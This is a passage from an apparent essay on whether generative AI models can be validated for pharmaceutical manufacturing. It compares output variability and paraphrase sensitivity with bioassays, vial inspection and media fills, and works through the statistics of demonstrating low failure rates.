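| Picking a humorous edit of a name | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Recognising geometric shapes | 0.0% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

The model chose the same option nearly every time on the directions task, so a validation team could almost ignore the variation there. On college mathematics, half the questions received more than one answer, which is too much variation to ignore. Longer answers were less stable, which fits the explanation that a single changed token changes the text that follows.

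Those models are now old, but newer ones differ just as widely. *The Great Pretender* (2026) repeated prompts at temperature zero on two models from the same vendor, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly the same text in 98.5 percent of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.5 percent. Consumer products almost never give identical text. *Ask Again* found it in at most 0.062 percent of pairs of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity.

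Models' decisions are more stable than their wording, though again not uniformly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations, running each case ten times per model at temperature 1. The median model made the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten runs on 82 percent of the cases, including many on which physicians were sharply divided. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 on repeated appraisals of two cancer papers and classified 92.3 percent of its 480 responses as stable.

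Answers were much less consistent in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), in which eight models each answered the same crisis scenarios five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of prompts, with rates ranging from 72 percent for Gemini to 25 percent for DeepSeek. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement is more likely with two options than with several, so the format may explain part of the gap between the medical and military results. Still, consistency on one task is a poor guide to consistency on another, so a company would have to measure it on its own tasks.

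It would also have to decide what to compare. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, two long reports can be similar in nearly everything and still disagree about whether to release a batch. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) contains an example. Claude 4.7 answered 92.2 percent of 270 prompts consistently over ten runs, by the researchers' measure. Yet when they asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe, one answer was that it guarantees two things and another was that it guarantees only one. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality.

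Premise 3 of the argument against validation, that a generative model may give different outputs for identical inputs, is true of most hosted services as vendors now sell them, but false of generative models in general. The article in ISPE's magazine was mistaken to treat variation as inherent to them. Nondeterminism is an engineering choice, made mostly for speed, and operators can reverse it, usually by accepting slower responses. The result of the "identical inputs" test in the draft Annex 22 therefore depends on the installation, and the same frozen model can fail on a vendor's busy server and pass on a company's own machine.

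### Repeatable, robust to rewording, correct

When a system always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can rerun a disputed decision and see exactly what the operator saw, and an outside auditor with the same installation can check the record bit by bit. Engineers can also trace a fault knowing that they can reproduce it. But repeatability doesn't guarantee that the system will give an equivalent answer when someone words the question differently, or that the answer is right. Those properties need separate tests.

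Repeatable answers are not necessarily correct, as the maths experiment by Xin and colleagues shows. In SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen's text never changed with the load and its accuracy was 93.6 percent, so it got about 6 percent of the problems wrong in exactly the same words every time. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) found larger shares of repeated wrong answers on a harder test of general knowledge. They asked three models of 50 to 80 billion parameters each question ten times at the low temperature of 0.3. Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of the questions received the same wrong answer at least nine times. The tool in Bhandari's case, which kept rating a packaging site's deviations too low, had the same fault.

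Variation between runs can reveal errors. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature of one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 72B, from 0.3 to 1.0, its average accuracy barely changed, from 82.6 to 82.3 percent. But the share of questions it consistently got wrong fell from 15 to 10 percent, as it began to give different answers to some of them across runs. A company that runs a model several times can send questions with conflicting answers to a person. If it forces a single fixed answer, it loses that warning unless it runs the model with several seeds. Temperature zero is also not always the most accurate setting. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), it gave the best overall accuracy in only 60 percent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

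Rewording is the more serious problem for a factory, because real inputs seldom repeat. One operator writes that the press "tripped after the feeder jammed", and another writes that "a blockage upstream caused an automatic stop". A perfectly repeatable model could consistently classify the first report as high risk and the second as low. Tests that repeat identical inputs would not reveal this inconsistency.

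In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording a question affected the answers of 13 models, using deterministic decoding to rule out random sampling as the cause. They had another model reword factual and mathematical questions, then removed any versions that changed the meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0 percent on the original maths problems to an average of 89.7 percent across the different wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst cases, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result over all wordings on 23 percent of questions, with one right and the other wrong, and 47 percent of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results.

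Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the rewrites they checked had exactly the same meaning as the original. Changes in meaning may therefore explain some of the conflicts, but the conclusions held under stricter checks. A greater limitation is that the newest models date from 2025.

Systems that answer questions about medical images have the same weakness. *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded clinical questions without changing their meaning, again on deterministic settings, and found that the share of answers that flipped differed elevenfold between models. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that one model was 78.7 percent accurate on a collection of chest X-rays, even though rewording flipped 74 percent of its predictions. That model could have passed an acceptance criterion based on accuracy alone.

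Developers can train a model to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed a model's answers to 23 of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. After additional training to reduce these changes, rewording changed its answers to seven. The training did not improve accuracy. The model answered 133 questions correctly before it and 130 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

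Newer general-purpose models may be less sensitive to rewording. Dalla Pria and colleagues also reworded their bird flu questions in five ways, and GPT-5 scored higher for consistency across the wordings than across exact repeats. That result is weaker than it looks because they averaged the 30 answers to each wording before comparing them. Averaging removes most of the variation between single answers, and a user in a factory receives only one answer.

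A company can test for this before approval by including several wordings of each case in its test set, preferably taken from reports that different people wrote about similar events. If the installation is repeatable, testers need to run each wording only once. Otherwise, they must run each wording several times and then separate the effect of the wording from the variation between runs of the same wording.

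## How assays, inspections and people are approved despite their variability

Regulators have long accepted laboratory tests, inspections and manual work in medicines factories, even though repeating them does not give exactly the same result. This is the strongest objection to premise 2, which says that a company demonstrates software will keep performing by showing that identical inputs give identical outputs. Limiting the premise to software does not by itself answer the objection, because software has to meet the same general standard of consistent performance as the rest of the factory. A defender of the premise would still have to explain why a laboratory may meet that standard with measured variation but a program may not.

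### A laboratory test on living cells

Makers of biological medicines measure the strength of a batch with a bioassay, a test of its effect on living material such as cells. Typically, an analyst exposes cells to several dilutions of the batch and of a reference standard, then compares the two sets of responses. A result of 1.00 means the batch is as strong as the standard. Cells, reagents and analysts differ from day to day, so a second run on the same sample might give 0.94 or 1.07.

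The laboratory validates the assay by measuring this variation. Under EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), it first writes a protocol that states the assay's purpose, the characteristics to be tested and the limits for each. These characteristics include accuracy, which is how close the results come to an accepted true value, and precision, which is how close they come to one another. In the guideline's example for bioassays, the laboratory runs at least three replicates at each of at least five strengths within a short time. Different analysts then repeat the work over several days so that the study includes the differences expected in routine use.

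The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, gives an example in *Biological Assay Validation* in which a batch passes if its measured strength is between 0.71 and 1.41. The laboratory wants less than a 1 percent chance that the assay's own errors will push a batch of exactly the right strength outside that range. USP calculates a chance of 0.48 percent if the assay reads no more than 12 percent too high or too low on average, single runs vary by about 8 percent, and each reported result averages three runs. Averaging reduces the variation from 8 percent to about 4.5 percent. A laboratory whose assay proves too variable can add more runs.

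USP then checks the average error against its limits. Eight measurements of a sample with a true strength of 1.00 average 1.05, an error of about 5 percent. That is below the 12 percent limit, but eight measurements leave some doubt about the true average error, so USP calculates a range of plausible values (a 90 percent confidence interval) and requires all of it to lie within the limits. The interval runs from 0.07 to 10.1 percent, so the assay passes, even though it probably reads slightly high because the interval excludes zero. A more serious danger is that a laboratory that takes too few measurements may find no statistically significant error in an assay that is badly wrong, and USP does not accept such a finding as evidence of acceptable performance.

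Once the assay is in use, the laboratory plots its results on control samples over time to catch drift. After a serious modification, the laboratory must validate the assay again or run a study linking the new version to the old one.

### Inspecting vials with the Knapp method

Inspectors who check filled vials for stray particles either accept or reject each vial, whereas a bioassay produces a number. The same inspector may decide differently about the same vial on a second look. *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection* (Knapp, 1999) describes a 1940 court case in which the FDA alleged that a company's ampoules contained visible particles. On the witness stand, the experienced inspector who had reported the contamination could not tell the good ampoules from the contaminated ones, and the case was dismissed.

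Julius Knapp's solution was to treat each vial as having a probability of rejection, which a company can estimate by having people inspect the vial many times. Knapp and Kushner (1980) described the method in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*. The drug company Schering-Plough needed it to validate a semi-automated inspection system, and companies still use the method to compare machines with human inspectors.

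A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how a LEO Pharma factory applied it. The factory assembled a test kit in which 10 percent of the units contained known particles and the rest were sound. Five inspectors each examined the kit ten times, which gave 50 decisions per unit. Units that the inspectors rejected at least 70 percent of the time formed the "reject zone", those rejected less than 30 percent of the time formed the "acceptance zone", and the rest formed the "gray zone". The machine then inspected the same units 50 times. To pass, the machine had to detect units in the reject zone at an average rate at least equal to the inspectors' rate.

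Suppose a small kit contains six defective vials, with these results:

| Particle in the vial | Rejected by people | Zone | Rejected by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass splinter | 100% | Reject | 100% |
| Steel fragment | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| Rubber particle | 86% | Reject | 92% |
| Long fibre | 74% | Reject | 66% |
| Short fibre | 48% | Gray | 90% |
| Glass speck | 12% | Acceptance | 40% |

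Only the first four vials count. The inspectors' average is (100 + 96 + 86 + 74) / 4 = 89.0 percent and the machine's is (100 + 100 + 92 + 66) / 4 = 89.5 percent, so the machine passes. Its much better results on the short fibre and the speck do not count, and the average hides its weaker result on the long fibre. ISPE has published a similar criticism, that the method is inadequate for detailed analysis along several dimensions. Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, recommend comparing people and machines within each category of defect, which would reveal the problem with fibres.

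Four vials are also far too few to show that a difference of half a percentage point is real. A3P explains how to find the number of runs needed from published statistical tables. If people and machine both detect 88 percent, the tables give a total of 914 inspections of reject-zone units, so a kit with 80 such units needs 12 runs and one with 30 needs 31. By the same formula, a kit with four would need 229. Those runs would measure the detection rates for the four vials very precisely but would provide no information about other kinds of particles.

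An average of 89 percent means that a single inspection misses about one in nine of the defects that people usually see. Manufacturers accept this because inspection is one control among several. Posset and colleagues describe a practice in which staff take a random sample of the accepted vials from every batch and inspect it again by hand. The sample must contain no critical defects. New inspectors must find every critical defect in a qualification kit without rejecting too many sound vials (a typical limit is 5 to 10 percent), and they requalify at least once a year. Staff check inspection machines with a test kit before and after each batch.

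Automated inspection also complicates the "identical inputs" rule in the draft Annex 22. When the LEO Pharma factory sent the same vial past the cameras 50 times, the machine did not always reach the same decision. Particles and bubbles move in the liquid, so each pass can produce a different picture. The software may well give the same answer for the same picture, which is all the draft requires of a model. Regulators have accepted for decades that the inspection as a whole can give different answers for the same vial.

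The factory had to check why the machine rejected a vial as well as whether its decisions were correct. The product may contain harmless air bubbles, which can look like particles on camera, and a machine that rejects a defective vial because of a bubble has not detected the defect. After the first tests, staff had about 4,000 image sequences to review.

Knapp argued the reverse of premise 2, namely that a company breaches GMP if it validates an inspection system without accounting for the probabilistic nature of inspection. In his view, a single pass or fail result for each vial was inadequate evidence, and companies should measure the variation instead.

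### Testing people and process together

Some processes depend so heavily on people that testing the equipment alone would prove little. Drapeau's comparison, the test with nutrient medium, is called an aseptic process simulation, or media fill. Operators fill vials with the medium under representative room conditions and perform all the manual interventions that the real process requires. The company then incubates the vials, and any growth reveals contamination.

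Drapeau, who has spent much of his career running these simulations, recalls one that failed because of an operator's technique, although nothing was wrong with the equipment. Good operators also cannot make up for a contaminated room. Manufacturers have to repeat the simulations because people remain a source of variation.

### Two proposals for generative models

Klimas uses visual inspection as his precedent. He proposes that companies validate the software around a model in the usual way, including its access controls, audit trail and connections to other systems. They would also qualify the model's performance much as they qualify an inspector. In his view, a company that validated only the software would have a compliant IT system but no measure of how well the model performs.

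He describes the second part as a cycle of defining, challenging, qualifying, monitoring and requalifying. For a language model that sorts deviation reports into low, medium and high risk, for example, the company first defines good performance, including the share of mistakes it will tolerate at each level of severity. It then challenges the model with a controlled set of past reports, chosen to expose failures, and qualifies it if the results meet the limits. In use, the company monitors both the incoming reports and the model's performance, investigates when either drifts, and requalifies the model periodically. Retraining the model or adjusting a threshold goes through change control.

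Klimas supports this with the principle, found in several existing rules, that a company may replace an accepted method with one that performs at least as well. But he leaves open the acceptance criteria and the thresholds for drift. For vial inspection, the industry has worked out both over more than forty years. A company that adopted his cycle for deviation reports would have to set its own criteria and thresholds and defend them to an inspector.

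Drapeau would qualify the person, system, version and use together, as in a media fill, and reassess whenever any of the four changes, so nobody could be "AI qualified" in general. The use must also be narrow. For example, determining the probable cause of a new deviation is a separate use from finding and summarising old deviation reports for an investigator, and it needs much stronger evidence even if the model and the records are the same. The company must show that the system is capable of the task before it tests whether a person can supervise it.

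Drapeau's tests check whether the reviewer can spot a fabricated reference, a causal claim that the evidence does not support, or an altered fact while working under realistic time pressure. The need to plant such errors is a difference from the media fill, which Drapeau partly acknowledges. Microbes grow in a contaminated vial whether or not anyone suspected a problem, but a false sentence looks like a true one, and the reviewer sees only the finished text, with no reliable record of how the model arrived at it.

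Klimas's test measures the model's errors alone, while Drapeau's measures those that remain after human review. If a model rates 10 percent of high-risk reports too low and the reviewer corrects half of them, Klimas's test would show an error rate of 10 percent and Drapeau's would show 5 percent. A company would probably want both figures, since the second depends on how alert the reviewer is. Drapeau's approach also takes more work. A site with 20 reviewers and three uses would have to qualify 60 combinations, and qualify them all again for each new version of the model.

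### Where the analogy breaks down

A bioassay measures one quantity, so the laboratory can set a limit on the size of its errors and reduce them by averaging several runs. Good results at 1.00 and 1.41 are also evidence about a sample at 1.20. None of this applies to a model that writes an explanation of why a tablet press stopped. If one run attributes the stop to the motor and the next attributes it to the feeder, the two answers cannot be averaged, and there is no scale on which a new fault lies between two faults from the test set.

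A company can measure errors in free text by having experts count particular kinds, such as fabricated references, but the resulting rate covers only the errors it thought to count. Vial inspection has the same limitation, since a kit contains only known defects and staff must add new ones as they find them. The limitation matters more for text because a page can go wrong in many more ways than a vial can.

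The analogy works much better when the model can give only a few answers. Under the ICH guideline, laboratories may use a misclassification rate to measure the accuracy of procedures that sort samples into categories. A model that must answer "low", "medium" or "high" can be assessed the same way even if it occasionally changes its answer, because the company can measure how often the answer changes and in which direction.

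Another difference is that people do not all make the same mistakes. In the example kit, an inspector misses the long fibre 26 percent of the time, but two inspectors working independently both miss it only about 7 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller for defects that are hard for everyone, such as the glass speck, which both would miss 77 percent of the time. A second person can still catch defects the first missed, which a second copy of a model with repeatable outputs cannot do. Posset and colleagues warn that inspection machines are also likely to miss the same defects on a second run, and advise that a qualified person choose the method for any re-inspection. Random sampling makes a language model's answers vary, but repeated runs are still not independent inspections, since Pinhanez and colleagues saw some wrong answers repeated in nine or more runs out of ten.

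Shared errors also spread further. An inspector with failing eyesight affects only the vials on her own shifts, while a faulty model can make the same mistake at every site that uses it, starting on the same day. Klimas does not think that unexpected behaviour is necessarily more common in AI than in people, but he accepts that in AI it can be "more abrupt, more systemic, and harder to anticipate" without explicit controls for drift. Monitoring works well for gradual decline but less well for an abrupt failure, which may affect many batches before the next review.

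Klimas asks whether AI faces the same standard as people, and the answer depends on the task. Vial inspectors have to reach a measured standard, but people who investigate deviations mostly do not. American rules require investigators to have suitable education, training and experience, but few companies have measured how often investigators' conclusions are wrong, which leaves no baseline for a model to match. GMP rules compensate for the missing measurements by requiring that people are supervised and that a named person is answerable for each important decision. A model cannot take on that responsibility, which in Klimas's view stays with the company's management. Drapeau cites an FDA warning letter from April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

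The objection to premise 2 still succeeds. Validation has never required identical outputs, so varying outputs do not by themselves prevent a company from validating a model. In the accepted cases, the company has measured how the results vary under conditions like those of routine use and has shown that the variation stays within tolerable limits for the purpose. This condition is stricter than the critics sometimes admit. A model that assigns one of three risk classes could meet it with a good enough test set. For a model that writes root-cause explanations, the company would first have to establish what errors are possible.

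## How much testing can show about rare failures

A company that validates a model with varying answers has to measure how often the model fails. The rarer the failures it must rule out, the more cases it has to test. The simplest calculation assumes that no test fails. Suppose a language model sorts deviation reports by risk, and let $p$ be the share of all reports in normal use that it puts in the wrong class. The model gets a randomly chosen report right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independently chosen reports all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, an unbroken run of correct answers is unlikely, so such a run lets the company rule out large values of $p$. By convention, it rules out any value that would produce the run no more than 5 percent of the time:

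$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The company needs 2,995 reports without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 29,956 to show that it is below one in ten thousand. A good approximation is $n \approx 3/p$, because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to safety tests of AI models and gets 299 prompts for a rate of 1 percent. A single failure raises each required number by more than half. The last column of the table assumes a site that writes 10,000 deviation reports a year.

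| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures | Cases needed, one failure | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 1 |

Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards these totals. To learn how often the model rates a high-risk report too low, the company needs 2,995 high-risk reports. At a site where one report in twenty is high risk, that means an archive of about 60,000 reports, or six years' output.

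Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence means a test would finish without a failure at most 5 percent of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the model's failure rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the company knew before the test.

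Good models can fail the test too. A model with a true failure rate of one in ten thousand has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 cases. After a failure, the company may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing.

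### Why repeating a prompt adds little

In the formula, $n$ is the number of independent cases, and running the same report again may not add one. A team with only 200 test reports might run each one ten times and enter $n = 2{,}000$, which would put the failure rate below 0.15 percent. That would be correct if every report had the same small chance of failing on every run. But if the model always gets certain reports wrong and never fails on the others, runs two to ten only reproduce the result of the first, so the team has 200 cases and a bound of about 1.5 percent. At the site with 10,000 reports a year, the team would believe it had ruled out more than 15 wrong classifications a year, when it had only ruled out more than about 150.

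Language models often fail on particular inputs, as Pinhanez and colleagues found. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern with school maths problems written as templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed only in names and numbers. In one template, the problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. Two other models had templates on which a single value accounted for more than 80 percent of failures. A tester whose sample left out 2/7 could rerun the remaining problems any number of times and still miss most of the failures.

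Real models fall between the two extremes, but the available measurements are close to the pessimistic one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge the same answers ten times each. On the main set of answers, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and under their statistical model, more repeats could never raise that number above two. If a deviation classifier behaved the same way, running 200 reports ten times each would provide as much information as roughly 214 to 362 independent cases, which would put the bound on the failure rate between 0.8 and 1.4 percent.

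Even a large number of answers can be weak evidence about rare failures if they come from few prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. The researchers accounted for this repetition by averaging the failure rates of the individual prompts. If failures depend entirely on the prompt, 9,000 answers without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.3 percent.

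Even different prompts may not be independent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that widely used tests contain clusters of related prompts, so counting every prompt as a separate case overstates the evidence. In Bhandari's packaging site case, no number of extra reports from the sterile site would have revealed the fault.

Measures of consistency have the same weakness as repeated prompts. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper on banking, proposes using stability, variation between prompts, and agreement with people as evidence of reliable reasoning.

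Since failures cluster, testers can save effort by focusing on the inputs most likely to fail. Kim and colleagues first ran a small sample to find which values tended to cause failures, then tested those values more often and weighted each result by how often the input would normally occur. For one model and template, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. The method needs a complete list of possible inputs, the probability of each one and a correct answer for each. The researchers had all three because they had built the templates, but a company has none of them for deviation reports written by its staff.

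### The limits for very reliable software

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power met the limits of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000 computers.

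Butler and Finelli found that finding and fixing faults one by one would also take too long. They extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had debugged six programs. For one of these, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same target would take only 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second. A model that processes about thirty reports a day is much closer to the exception. But Butler and Finelli also warned that testers have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

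Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a failure-free record says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

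After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a 50 percent chance of a billion more.

Mechanical engineers can avoid this problem by overbuilding, because a beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually lacks this continuity, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. The fraction 2/7 is an example, since it looks no harder than 3/7.

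Other engineers later cited the 1993 paper as setting a hard limit on what testing could demonstrate, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one. They had shown how much failure-free operation each claim requires, and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the answers could be trusted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

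These results rule out approving a language model for flight control on testing alone. Most proposed uses in medicines manufacturing have far less strict reliability requirements. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical requirement that fewer than 2.5 percent of a customer-support model's conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. By the zero-failure formula, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough to show this. Showing that a report classifier fails less than once in a thousand reports would be expensive but feasible.

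### Evidence from before the test

The calculations so far leave out anything the company knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used such a method and concluded that, for ultra-high reliability, nearly all the confidence would have to come from the prior. For less demanding targets, a well-founded prior can greatly reduce the testing needed.

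Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The standard method requires 275 million miles. In their method, the assessor states only how confident she is that the car already meets a design goal, here a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with that statement. If she is 90 percent confident, 69 million miles are enough. If she is 10 percent confident, the car needs 476 million miles, more than the standard method requires.

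The same method applies to the report classifier, with a limit of one in a thousand and a design goal of one in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the model either just meets the goal or sits exactly at the limit, and each correct answer slightly raises the odds that it meets the goal. An assessor with 90 percent confidence starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95 percent. The odds must slightly more than double, which takes 755 reports classified without an error. An assessor with 10 percent confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a 171-fold increase, which takes 5,191.

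Justifying the 90 percent is difficult. For the car, the justification can come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Engineers cannot check a language model's parameters that way, and a vendor's benchmark scores show how the model performed on other people's inputs. A factory's strongest prior evidence would probably be the same frozen model's good record on similar reports at another site.

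*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates results for a set of plausible priors, rather than just one, and reports the range. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it suits a report classifier but not systems that carry memory from one task to the next.

Bayesian methods also show that a very long run of tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some doubt about whether the test results are independent. Such a run may mean that the software is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or that the testers are missing failures. These other explanations become more plausible as the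 run grows. If the software might be entirely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. By their formula, an assessor who is initially 70 percent confident that there are no faults, and who gives 10 percent probability to results being correlated, can never get above about 87.5 percent without a different kind of evidence, however many tests succeed.

### Choosing representative inputs

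Every bound above applies only to inputs like those in the test. Reliability engineers describe normal use with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each occurs. The designers of a reactor's shutdown system can derive one from the plant. General-purpose language models have no agreed profile, and the FDA has said that their possible inputs and outputs may be too many to sample.

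The choice of profile can matter more than the sample size. Zhao cites work with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. The expected score is about 84 percent if four-fifths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, but about 62 percent if the proportions are reversed. A larger sample of either set would measure performance on that set more precisely, but it wouldn't help predict which mix of questions the user will ask.

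Profiles also have to cover differences in wording and format within a single kind of input. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt's format shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

A manufacturer can predict what inputs its model will receive better than the maker of a chatbot can, at least for narrow tasks. Its archive of deviation reports shows which kinds of deviation occur, how often, and how staff describe them. A random sample from that archive is a reasonable profile of the inputs if it covers every site where the model will run. The manufacturer has much less evidence about the inputs when staff can type any question they like.

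### Test cases the model may have seen

The archive is less useful if some of its reports were in the model's training data. If a model answers 2,995 reports correctly but had memorised half of them, only about 1,500 tested its ability on new material, and the statistical bound doubles to 0.2 percent. A company could correct for this if it knew the share of memorised cases, but it usually can't find out because, as Drapeau notes, users of a vendor's model cannot check whether the reports were in its training data.

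Some evidence suggests that remembering test problems, or at least being familiar with them, inflates models' scores. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models did almost perfectly on a well-known set of maths problems but did worse when researchers changed the names and numbers. The drop does not prove that the models had memorised the originals, since the new numbers may have made the problems harder.

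Confidential reports are less likely than public documents to be in a vendor's training data, unless someone has pasted them into a service that trains on its users' inputs. Reports written after the developer froze the model largely avoid this problem. The site with 10,000 reports a year would collect 2,995 of them in about four months, but collecting 2,995 high-risk ones would take six years, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. For rare and serious errors, a company may therefore have to choose between a test set that is large enough and one that is certainly new.

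### Grading open-ended answers

When a model assigns one of three risk classes, a program can compare its answer with the class that experts chose, but a person has to read and judge an explanation of why a tablet press stopped. If an expert needs ten minutes for each explanation, grading 2,995 takes about 500 hours and grading 29,956 takes about 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years. People also miss errors when they grade. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions.

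Developers often use another language model as the grader, which is quick but introduces errors. Zhang and Martinez measured these errors on the fairly easy task of deciding whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the set in which half the answers were correct, the best of their seven graders was wrong on 4.7 percent of items, a 32-billion-parameter model on 6.6 percent, and the smallest on 45 percent. All seven were open-weight models of modest size, and the strongest current models may do better. But a model that grades root-cause explanations often has no reference answer to compare them with.

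The effect of grading errors depends on their direction. If a grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers, it will flag about 150 out of 2,995 as failures, and experts will have to check them, which is tedious but manageable. Wrongly accepted answers do little harm if they are random. A grader that misses a random 5 percent of failures raises the bound on the failure rate only from 0.1 to about 0.105 percent.

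The serious problem is a grader that always accepts the same kind of mistake. Suppose both the model and the grader classify packaging faults as harmless. The grader will then pass every wrong answer about packaging, and more tests will not reveal the error. Zhang and Martinez found that repeated judgments are strongly correlated, so asking the grader again doesn't help much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran its graders 50 times per question, found diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs. A second grader helps only if it misses different mistakes, and Zhao notes that agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share.

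Statistical methods can correct for a grader's errors only if those errors are estimated properly. Zhang and Martinez tested a common method that infers error rates from repeated judgments, without human labels, and assumes the judgments are independent. It underestimated the graders' total error in all 42 settings. Their own version, which allows for correlation between judgments, did much better on the main set. *TAME* (2026), a proposal for deciding when a self-improving AI system may adopt a change, notes in its limitations that if a grader's bias has a known maximum, its guarantee still holds with twice that maximum added. If the bias is unknown, the guarantee is void.

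A company can estimate the bias by having experts grade a random sample of the answers that the automatic grader accepted, as manufacturers reinspect a sample of accepted vials. But by the same formula, the experts would have to read 2,995 accepted answers and find no errors to show that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong, which removes most of the saving. An automatic grader is therefore more useful for finding faults during development than for proving that serious ones are rare.

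### The missing human baseline

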